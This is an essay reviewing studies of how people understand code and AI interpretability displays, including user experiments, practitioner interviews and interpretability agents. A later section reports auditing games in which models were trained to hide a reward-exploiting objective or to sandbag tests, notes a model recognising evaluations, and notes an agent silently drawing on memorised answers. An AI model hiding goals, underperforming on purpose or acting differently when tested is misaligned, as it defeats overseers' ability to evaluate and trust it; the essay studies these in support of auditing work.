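Software researchers have tried many ways of checking understanding. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, catalogued 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019. Many used more than one of these tasks:

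| What participants had to do | Studies | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Whether they understood anything the questions didn't cover |
| Work out what the program outputs | 26 | Whether they know what the code is for |
| Summarise the code | 22 | Whether they could predict its details |
| Rate how understandable the code is | 10 | Whether they understood it correctly |
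| Recall the code | 7 | Whether they memorised it without understanding it |
| Find a fault | 7 | Whether they understood the rest of the code |
| Fix a fault | 3 | How much they owe to skill at solving problems |

The idea of testing recall came from chess research. Simon and Chase showed that expert players easily remember meaningful positions but not random ones, which suggests that people remember what makes sense to them. In an early experiment, Shneiderman found that programmers who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it. But Wyrich and colleagues object that people can recite code without grasping its purpose, or know what it does and forget the exact lines. Fixing a fault does require understanding, but it also requires a good deal else, so it is an imperfect test too.

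Small changes to a task can change what it measures. Feitelson points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that people who can see the code can work out its output by following one instruction at a time. If the experimenter takes the code away before asking for the output, people need some grasp of what the code does as a whole. Similarly, people can find a missing bracket without knowing what a program is for, but they need an idea of what it should do to notice that a whole step is missing, like the line missing from the sales report in Vessey's experiment.

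The results of an experiment can depend on the choice of code and task. In a 1983 study of a 102-line Pascal program, indentation had some effect on how well people answered questions about the code. A much later replication, which asked people to predict the output of 17-line functions, found no important effect. Feitelson suggests that the replication's code and task may have given people little reason to use indentation.

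Time and errors can also give different results, even on the same task. Ajami and colleagues compared ordinary loops with unusual ones. People took slightly longer over loops that counted down, but made more errors with loops that started or ended in an unexpected place. Feitelson interprets time as reflecting how difficult code is, and errors as reflecting how far it departs from what people expect. An experimenter who timed only the correct answers could miss the problems caused by unexpected code.

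Eye trackers record which lines people look at, in what order and for how long, and scanners record brain activity while people read. More than a quarter of the catalogued studies from the 2010s used such physiological measures. These measures provide evidence about attention and effort, but someone can concentrate hard on the right line and still draw the wrong conclusion, as several people did with ranked lists of suspicious code.

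This makes it less surprising that Wyrich later found that common measures of comprehension mostly don't correlate with each other. Some measure different abilities, and others measure the same ability badly. Yet 37 of the 95 studies measured comprehension in only one way.

### A made-up score beside the code

Another weakness of self-ratings is that a number on the screen can shift them. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 master's students three Java methods to study. Beside each method they showed a made-up "understandability" score on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). The score was always 4 for 20 of the students and always 8 for the other 23.

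For five inputs to each method, the students had to state what the method would return and what it should return according to its documentation. These could differ because the code might contain faults. The students then rated the method's difficulty on the same scale as the displayed score.

| | Students shown 4 | Students shown 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty rating per method | 5.1 | 6.9 |
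| Average performance (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The students had read the same code and performed equally well on average, but those who saw the higher score found the code considerably harder. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on performance, since the 95 percent interval extends to about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction.

The performance measure has a flaw of its own. It combines correctness with speed:

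performance = (correct answers / 30) × (1 − time taken / longest time anyone took)

Suppose the slowest student took 40 minutes. A student who got everything right in 30 minutes would score 1 × (1 − 30/40) = 0.25, while one who got half the answers wrong in 10 minutes would score 0.5 × (1 − 10/40) ≈ 0.38. Because the less accurate student would score higher, it is safer to report accuracy and time separately.

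Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, tested the same idea on 256 people with a less obtrusive hint. Before seeing any code, one group read that an expert system had rated its difficulty as 3 out of 10, another read that the rating was 8, and a third read nothing about difficulty. For the harder of two methods, students gave average ratings of 4.7 after the low hint, 5.3 without a hint and 6.2 after the high one. For the easier method, the students' median rating was 2 in all three groups. The difficulty of the code affected ratings more than the hint did, but the hint's effect was also significant. The researchers found no sign that professionals were less affected by the hint than students, although only 50 professionals took part.

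An experimenter could cause the same shift by reassuring a nervous participant that the code isn't too hard. Wyrich and colleagues therefore recommend more robust measures, such as whether participants correctly answer questions about the code.

Interpretability displays contain many such numbers, including scores for how well a label fits a feature and how complete a graph is. A high score could make users feel that they understand a feature or graph better than they do. This is an inference from the experiments on code, but researchers could easily test it by showing different users different scores for the same feature.

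### Predicting what a model will do

Users of interpretability tools can do tasks much like those in the software experiments:

| What users could do | Similar task with code | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output on new inputs | Predict a program's output | Whether they know how the model gets there |
| Predict when a feature is active | Say when a part of the program runs | What the model uses the feature for |
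| Predict the effect of an intervention | Predict the effect of changing a line | Whether the model normally works that way |
| Find a planted flaw | Find a fault | Whether they would notice a flaw they weren't looking for |
| Answer questions about a diagram | Answer questions about code | Whether the diagram is faithful |
| Rate their understanding or trust | Rate their understanding | Whether they are right |

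The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) finds that user studies typically measure how well people perform a task with explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, or what they say about their own understanding and trust. A person can do well on the first two measures without knowing how the model works.

Asking people to predict a model's outputs is a better test of whether they understand it. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used this approach to compare five explanation methods on models that classified text or tables of data. In one test, people studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output on new inputs without explanations. In the other, they predicted what the model would do after a change to an input. Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. People's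 ratings of the explanations also did not predict how much the explanations helped.

A prediction test is easy to pass if the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of quiz questions correctly. Someone who knows the answers and always predicts that the model will answer correctly will be right 90 percent of the time without having learned anything about the model, but will be wrong on every question the model misses. A good test therefore includes plenty of the model's mistakes and compares people who saw the explanation with people who didn't.

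People may predict a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about its mechanism. In the Dallas example, people who think the model works out the state first and people who think it memorised the answer will all predict "Austin". They would disagree about what happens when the Texas features are replaced with California ones. Asking users to predict such results before seeing them tests whether they understand the mechanism.

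### The PatchLens experiment

Lincroft and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments on people using tools from mechanistic interpretability. They recruited people without a formal background in AI through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to use either PatchLens with its tutorial or Transformer Explainer, an interactive introduction to how a language model is built. After they removed invalid submissions, 61 people remained.

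The participants spent about an hour on the whole study. After using their tool, they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text, including the difference between a model's confidence and its correctness. They then rated how well they could explain each of the nine topics the questions covered.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) | Difference (95% interval) |
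|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 0.16 (−0.33 to 0.65) |

The PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly but rated its understanding slightly higher. Neither difference is reliable, because both intervals include zero.

The interval in the first row includes a deficit of more than two and a half questions for PatchLens, which would be substantial on a test of 13, so the result doesn't show that the tools taught equally well. To show that, the whole interval would have to fit within a range too small to matter, such as half a question either way. The result does count against a large advantage for PatchLens, since the interval ends at about a third of a question in its favour.

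The experiment was also too small to detect a difference of the size it found. With 61 people, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.22, it would have needed roughly

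61 × (2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 198 people

The size of the gap also depends on details of the analysis, although Transformer Explainer was ahead in every version. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and leaving that question out reduces the gap to 0.91 questions out of 12. The researchers had also excluded six people, most of them for changing their answers about their background until they qualified. Including them reduces the gap to 0.54 questions out of 13.

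In both groups, people who rated their understanding higher tended to answer more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. But it isn't clear that people knew which topics they understood, and 15 of them gave all nine topics the same rating. They rated themselves just after answering the questions. If being tested lowers people's confidence, as it did in the study by Chromik and colleagues, they might have rated themselves higher before the test.

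PatchLens did change how people worked. Of the 32 who used it, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. Writing prompts is a good sign of engagement, but engaged people can still learn little.

Every group used a tool and nobody took the test beforehand, so the experiment can't show how much either tool taught. Also, the questions were about language models in general, so someone could answer all 13 correctly and still be unable to find out how a particular model arrives at "Austin".

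### More trust in a chatbot

A second experiment tested whether displaying a model's internal activity helps people anticipate its behaviour. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. A tool then estimated how strongly the chatbot would show 16 traits, arranged in eight opposing pairs such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic".

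To make these estimates, the researchers first found a direction in the model's internal activity for each pair:

trait direction = average activity in responses showing the trait − average activity in responses showing its opposite

A system prompt's score is how far the activity at the end of the prompt points in that direction, rescaled so that different traits can be compared.

All participants predicted the traits after writing their prompt. Then 42 of them saw the scores in a circular chart, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to talk to their chatbot and revise the prompt if they wanted to.

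The predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree). This looks like optimism, and the researchers conclude that people need such displays.

The predictions may have been better than that result suggests. They correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, so people had some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait. But participants couldn't know how much empathy the tool counted as the maximum, and they had to rate both halves of a pair on one scale. The researchers acknowledge that converting these ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

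More importantly, the researchers compared participants' predictions with the tool's scores, not with what the chatbots did. They had checked the scores on prompts that another language model wrote to request each trait at five strengths. The requested strength explained 34 percent of the variation in the scores for hallucination, the lowest of any trait, and up to 90 percent for the others. So when a participant and the tool disagreed about whether a chatbot would make things up, the participant may sometimes have been right.

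After the conversation, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in their chatbot than the others, with averages of 5.60 and 5.13 out of 7 (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust. The change in trust from before to after didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the result was the only significant one among ten comparisons of survey answers. If ten comparisons were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

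1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

These comparisons were not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The chart had no detectable effect on how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar trait scores. Yet people rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, because most sensible prompts produce a reasonably supportive chatbot.

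We can't tell from this experiment whether the chart improved understanding, because participants made their predictions before seeing it and never made new ones. Afterwards, they only rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and those ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had recorded every conversation, so they could have asked for new predictions and checked them against what each chatbot went on to say.

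If the extra trust was real, it could be harmful. People should trust a chatbot more only if they have learned something that justifies it. Some explanations of image classifiers made people trust wrong predictions.

### What a sound test would need

To test an interpretability tool, experimenters need a task about a particular network, and they need to know the correct answer. They could train one small network to use an intermediate step and another to memorise its answers, then ask people which is which. They could also train a flaw into a larger model, as in audits with planted faults. Either way, they would have to confirm that the network works as intended, because training can produce a different mechanism with the same outputs.

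Some participants should have the same model and the same amount of time but no tool. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people found the answer in the display or by trying a few prompts. A comparison with another tool, as in the PatchLens experiment, can show which tool helps more, but not whether either is better than no tool.

It would also help to give a third group a display that looks right but contains no useful information, such as one generated from a randomised network. If this group becomes just as confident as the people with the real tool, the confidence doesn't come from what the tool reveals. The group without a tool is still needed, because a meaningless display may do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system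 performed.

Confidence is worth recording, but only alongside a measure of whether people are right. Participants could predict the model's output in cases where the rival mechanisms disagree, predict the effect of an intervention, and give the probability that each prediction is correct. The experimenters could then calculate

overconfidence = average stated probability − share of correct predictions

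Someone who is 80 percent sure on average but right 55 percent of the time is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Ratings on a five-point scale can't give such a figure, because a 4 has no agreed meaning as a probability.

The experimenters should also decide how small a benefit they want to be able to detect, and recruit accordingly. For two groups and the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference, a common rule of thumb is

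people per group ≈ 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²

Reliably detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups requires 64 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.3 requires about 178. The median study in the catalogue by Wyrich and colleagues had 34 participants. With two groups of 17, a study can reliably detect only a difference of at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for a change to a display.

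In most of the catalogued experiments, each participant worked under every condition. This made differences in ability matter less, so the experiments needed fewer people. The same design would suit interpretability, where experts are scarce. Each expert could study one network with the tool and another without it, in random order. The two networks would have to be about equally difficult. Even then, what experts learned from the first network could help them with the second.

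The experimenters would need to test the tool on several networks, as well as with enough people. In the study by Lawrie and colleagues, good variable names helped more with some functions than with others. Similarly, an experiment with 200 participants and one network could show that a tool helped with that network, but not whether it would help with others.

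## Whole investigations by practitioners

Most experiments give people one step of an investigation, such as a display to read or a list to search. At work, people decide for themselves what to look at, what to test and when to stop. Studies of complete investigations can therefore show how much people bother to understand when nobody is testing their understanding.

### Programmers who understand no more than they need

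For *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues watched 28 professional developers at seven companies in Germany and Spain. Each developer worked for 45 minutes on a real task of their own while thinking aloud, then explained in an interview why they had worked that way. Maalej and colleagues later combined these observations with their survey.

One developer had to move a feature from one customer's version of a program to another's. The developer copied large blocks of code into the new version, disabled all of it, and restored a method only when the compiler reported it missing. Once the errors stopped, the developer knew which methods the feature needed without trying to understand how each one worked.

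Another developer copied some code and changed the copy, because he didn't know what else used the original and couldn't test everything afterwards. Half of the 28 developers copied code or documentation to reuse it. Roehm and colleagues conclude that developers try to avoid having to understand code, but most of those who copied code said they did it to save effort, and only a few said they did it to avoid understanding the code.

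Seventeen developers used the program's own interface to check whether it behaved as they expected, and 16 examined the running program with a debugger. Nine voiced questions or hypotheses, such as "the problem should be in method prepareItem". Others may have had hypotheses without voicing them.

Twenty-one developers got most of their information from the code and its comments, and only four relied mainly on documentation. Seventeen considered talking to colleagues more important than reading documentation. People who study a network have no equivalent colleague to ask, because nobody wrote the mechanism.

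### What programmers want to know

In 2006, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder catalogued 44 kinds of question that programmers ask while changing a program. They studied newcomers working on assigned changes to unfamiliar code, and industrial programmers making their own changes to code they knew. *Paper Reading* (2022), a set of notes on the work, lists the four groups into which they sorted the questions. The examples in this table are invented:

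| Group | A question about a program | A question about the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a focus point | Where does the program print the invoice? | Which features are active on "Dallas"? |
| Expanding a focus point | What calls this function? | What does the "Texas" feature influence? |
| Understanding a subgraph (several connected pieces) | How do these functions calculate the total? | How do "Texas" and "capital" lead to "Austin"? |
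| Over groups of subgraphs | What else will change if I alter the tax rules? | Does the model use the same route for Oakland? |

A feature browser helps with the first question about Dallas, and an attribution graph helps with the second and third. The fourth is harder because each graph covers a single prompt, so the user has to compare several graphs.

The questions people ask also depend on their tools. *Live Programming and Software Evolution* (2019) partly repeated the study with programmers who used a live programming environment, which let them change a program while it ran. In 17 sessions, the programmers asked 1,161 questions, including eight kinds that weren't in the original catalogue. Designers of interpretability tools could start from the catalogue, but they would also need to collect questions from people using the displays they build.

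### Data scientists and a suspicious spike at age 38

The most detailed study of people using interpretability tools in a realistic task is *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kaur, Nori and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often faced. They then built six such problems into a task for 11 other data scientists, using data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

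Each participant received the data, the model, a printed tutorial and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, the credit-sharing method from the study by Chromik and colleagues. The other six used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough to display directly:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(education) + *f*₃(hours worked) + …

Each function depends on one input, so the tool can draw it as a curve. Participants explored the data and the displays, then answered questions related to each problem.

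| Problem | What the task contained | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question about whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded in two forms | 3 of 11 |
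| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped into broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

The average participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. Most noticed the two that came from the question itself. Kaur and colleagues had put the other four into the data, and participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 cases. The marking was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

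The false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same false ages as the model, so it couldn't show whether the spike was real.

Several people trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason.

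Two participants, by contrast, made too little use of the tools. One became sceptical on realising that they didn't know how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer. The same person found it hard to judge the tool's output without a prior hypothesis.

Nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the displays made people miss faults they would otherwise have found. It does show that finding a fault takes more than a faithful display. The display correctly showed the spike in the model, but the user still had to ask why 38-year-olds should be unusually rich.

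### Explanations with the names mixed up

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of data scientists and others who used machine learning, and kept 197 responses. Some participants saw the tools' real output, while others saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. The rearranged explanations are close to the placebo display that a sound test of a tool would include.

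People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of what the explanations showed. But they were about as confident as the others that they understood the displays and that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it ready for use, 14 percent were neutral and 18 percent rated it unready.

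Kaur and colleagues asked people what the score on each kind of chart represented. At most 5.6 percent described it accurately, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the actual income category of the person being classified.

People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The correlations between experience and doubts about the explanations and the model were only −0.17 and −0.27, though Kaur and colleagues call them strong. Experience therefore accounted for about 3 and 7 percent of the variation, and these analyses were exploratory. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged explanations.

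Survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, and nothing happened if they approved a bad model. People might be more careful at work, where their decisions would have consequences and they could consult colleagues.

### Interpretability as shared work

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies about such work. They distinguish three roles, and one person can hold more than one. Builders develop the model. Breakers, such as doctors, business analysts and auditors, know what it should do and look for mistakes. Consumers use its predictions.

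Interviewees described a process that began before there was a model, when builders asked domain experts which inputs made sense. Once they had a model, the builders tested it on cases where the experts knew what it should do. The builders also looked for unusual cases that might break it, checked which inputs had the most influence, and compared successive versions. After release, they had to trace new failures, which could come from the surrounding software instead of the model.

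Many had tried SHAP or LIME, another method that weighs the inputs behind a single prediction, but were generally uneasy about both. One called LIME "highly volatile" because its results varied with the random seed and the inputs used. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he didn't consider that good enough.

Several interviewees saw explanations as a way to help people agree. One said interpretability was "about communication between people". Another said that discussions with colleagues in other roles sometimes revealed inputs that builders had coded badly. Such a colleague might have caught the three names for federal employees that 10 of the 11 participants in Kaur and colleagues' study missed.

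Working together can also spread unjustified trust. A design manager told Hong and colleagues that when enough people around you trust a system, it is natural to build on it without checking, which leads to "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". This is similar to how some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they record what people say about their work and because Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals.

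Three years later, *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reported interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, including formulating the problem and working across teams. Showing early designs to seven practitioners suggested that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching while they work.

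Seven people from one company are weak evidence for a claim about experts in general. But the claim is consistent with the survey, where years of experience didn't reliably keep people from being misled by a bad explanation. It also gives designers a reason to keep help available to experienced users.

These studies predate the spread of sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams for large language models. The census model had a short list of inputs with agreed names, such as age, while a user of a feature browser faces thousands or millions of features with uncertain labels. The findings about popularity and shared trust probably apply to the newer tools too, because they concern people more than any particular chart, but the detection rates can't be carried over. Practitioners' views also remain underexplored, according to *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, a more recent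 study of people in industry and universities.

### Looking for something planted in a language model

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group has to find it. The investigators can work as freely as they would in practice, and their findings can be checked against a known answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams also had access to the model's parameters and training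 data.

The game had only four teams, and access to the parameters and the data was given together, so the results can't show that anyone needed to look inside the model. A comparison would need more teams, some with the data but no tools for looking inside the model, and others with those tools but no data.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models. A red team of three or four people trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their true ability by deliberately underperforming on tests. The other three were harmless but could have odd behaviors that made them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

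| Round | Time allowed | Main methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading the models' answers, trying different prompts | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes for signs of deception in the internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

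In the first phase, the blue team accused all three innocent models and missed one of the guilty ones. Taylor and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but someone who tossed a coin for each model would do this badly fairly often. The chance of getting at most one of five right is

(1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 6 / 32 ≈ 19%

The result therefore gives no sign that the audit worked, but it doesn't show that the team's methods were worse than guessing.

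The internal evidence was mixed, because the probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. The team found the probes hard to interpret and validate, and relied too much on the models' answers and reactions to prompts. The most useful evidence came in the second phase, when the team trained each model on a correct answer to a test question. The sandbagger the team had missed improved sharply after a single example, but training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

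After the game, both teams tried more methods together, including sparse autoencoders, and some looked promising, but by then the teams knew which models were guilty. Taylor and colleagues warn that success then isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won. An investigator who knows the answer can recognise the relevant feature in a long list, just as a programmer who knows the fault can easily see why the faulty line is suspicious.

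The teams in the two games also had different tasks, so their success rates aren't comparable. Marks and colleagues' teams had to describe an unknown objective, while Taylor and colleagues' blue team knew which kind of behaviour to look for but not which models had it. The blue team's task is closer to a routine check, where most models may be harmless and a false accusation has consequences. Only one blue team took part, so luck and the team's skills could explain much of the outcome.

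A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that experimenters usually implant behaviours with narrow training, that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that it isn't clear whether a tool's success carries over to natural behaviours. Software researchers have the same difficulty with planted faults, but they can also use real faults that programmers have already fixed. Few natural behaviours of language models have been explained securely enough to give researchers a known answer to check findings against.

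### How much interpretability users read

Some interpretability researchers work like the developers who used code without studying it. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's investigation of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. The researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being tested with that on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The speaker calls these methods "incredibly stupid" and cites the work as an important influence on his thinking.

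This method doesn't require anyone to work out how the model recognises a test. That is reasonable if the aim is to see how the model behaves when it is less aware of being tested, just as the developer who moved a feature didn't need to understand every method. But the developer had a compiler to report missing pieces, whereas subtracting a direction can change other behaviour without any such warning. Claiming that the model is safe requires more understanding than improving the test does.

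The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study also limited their effort, but with poor results. They were asked about the data and the model, and many accepted the first plausible reading of a chart. They received no warning when that reading was wrong.

Reading more than seems necessary can be useful. At the end of *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, the first author resolves to test the simplest assumptions early in future projects and advises others to "re-run what others have seemingly done before", because slightly different set-ups can change the results. This is one researcher's lesson from one project, but it describes how unchecked assumptions can set back a project in ways that a short user study would never reveal.

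Nobody seems to have observed interpretability researchers at work as Roehm and colleagues observed developers. *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025) used a survey and interviews, and found that researchers' workflows were fragmented and that existing tools didn't support visualisation well enough. In November 2025, a group at Northeastern University, including three of PatchLens's developers, began interviewing researchers about their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability. Each interview takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to the group's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025). No results appear to be public yet.

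Such interviews can reveal which tasks frustrate researchers and why they choose one tool over another. Observers would have to watch researchers work or record their screens to learn how much of a graph they read before settling on an explanation. If the researchers studied a network with a known mechanism, observers could also check whether they had read enough. The researchers would still be using several tools and their own knowledge, so measuring the effect of one display would require a comparison group without it.

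Observation also reveals habits that people don't know they have. One developer in Roehm and colleagues' study wanted to find every use of a constant in a program, so he renamed it and looked at the compiler errors. His editor had a command for this, but he had used the editor for six years without knowing about it. He could hardly have mentioned the command if asked what was wrong with his tools.

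## When an AI agent does the reading

People who study networks increasingly leave the experiments to an AI agent, a language model that runs software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The person reads the agent's conclusion and perhaps some of the evidence behind it. Their task is then to decide whether to believe a few sentences of clear prose, rather than to make sense of a graph or a list of features.

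### How an agent investigates a circuit

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* starts with a circuit whose parts researchers have already located, and has to work out what each part does. Most parts are attention heads, units that each move information between words' positions. For each part, the agent goes through a loop:

1. It receives 20 example prompts and some first results, such as which words the head attends to.
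2. It lists three to five hypotheses that could explain the results.
3. It proposes experiments and gives a reason for each. Other software runs them.
4. It reads the new results, revises its hypotheses and proposes more experiments.
5. When it has no more experiments to run, it writes a short description of the part's role and the main evidence for it.

This took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool uses per part. A language model then grouped the parts that seemed to do the same job.

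One circuit came from the task in which John gives Mary some milk. To test whether a head responded only to giving, the agent wrote a prompt with no giving in it: "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".

### Agreement with a published explanation

The researchers took six circuits from earlier studies and had another language model, GPT-5, match the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the researchers doubt that this result means much.

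A published explanation can be wrong. One head in a small model had the published label "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the previous word. When researchers checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, that word received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

The agent may also know the answer in advance. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, about the circuit from the Mary and John task, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It had never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. To see how far it relied on memory, they mixed scrambled results into the real ones:

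result shown = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × scrambled result

Accuracy dropped sharply only when *α* was above 0.7. The agent must have used the results, because noise wouldn't affect an answer that came purely from memory. At lower noise levels, either memory or the remaining signal could have kept accuracy up.

Agreement with a published answer also doesn't show how the agent reached its own. The same language model did about as well when given one fixed batch of results to explain in a single pass. The extra rounds of experiments may have added little, or this scoring method may be unable to detect what they added.

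As an alternative, the researchers suggest swapping the parameters of two heads that the agent has grouped together. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. This test doesn't need a published answer, but it checks only whether the heads belong together, not whether the agent has described them correctly.

### Where agents go wrong when the answer is known

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark of tasks with known answers, covering 84 circuits with 163 labelled parts. Each circuit began as a short program, which software compiled into a network. Other researchers had then trained a more natural network to compute the same thing in the same places. For example, one program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives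 0, 1/2, 1/3. The role of every part is known because the program is known.

Their agent observes a part, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries another, up to three in all. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Language model | Circuit's task identified | Descriptions of parts (0 to 1) | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without error |
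|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 62% |

People also rated whether the agent's hypotheses about 17 parts followed from its observations, and the first three models averaged 1.94 out of 2. They had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code failed nearly half the time. Other plans tested only part of the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis about a spam-detecting circuit was that a part recognised spam by combining information from earlier words, but the proposed test did not check the combining.

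A hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be false, so the scores for descriptions are much lower than a reader would expect from the 1.94 out of 2. Without testing, the share of tasks identified fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen.

Programmers seem to go wrong earlier, when forming hypotheses. Many hypotheses in Vessey's debugging study contradicted the printout, and Alaboudi and LaToza's participants usually thought of only one or two explanations. People share agents' weakness in testing, since several of Vessey's novices never properly checked their repairs. The comparison is loose because the programmers and agents had different tasks and were scored differently. But it suggests that people reviewing an agent's work should check first whether it ran a test that could have failed, and then whether its hypothesis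 sounds sensible.

People can't tell from an agent's answer whether it intervened on the network. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without their prescribed loop. It identified the task about 77 percent of the time, as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

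Success on small circuits was also a poor predictor of success on a larger model. Khan and colleagues tested three of the language models on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it, which is an easy mistake to make with the logit lens.

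### Audits in which better evidence didn't help

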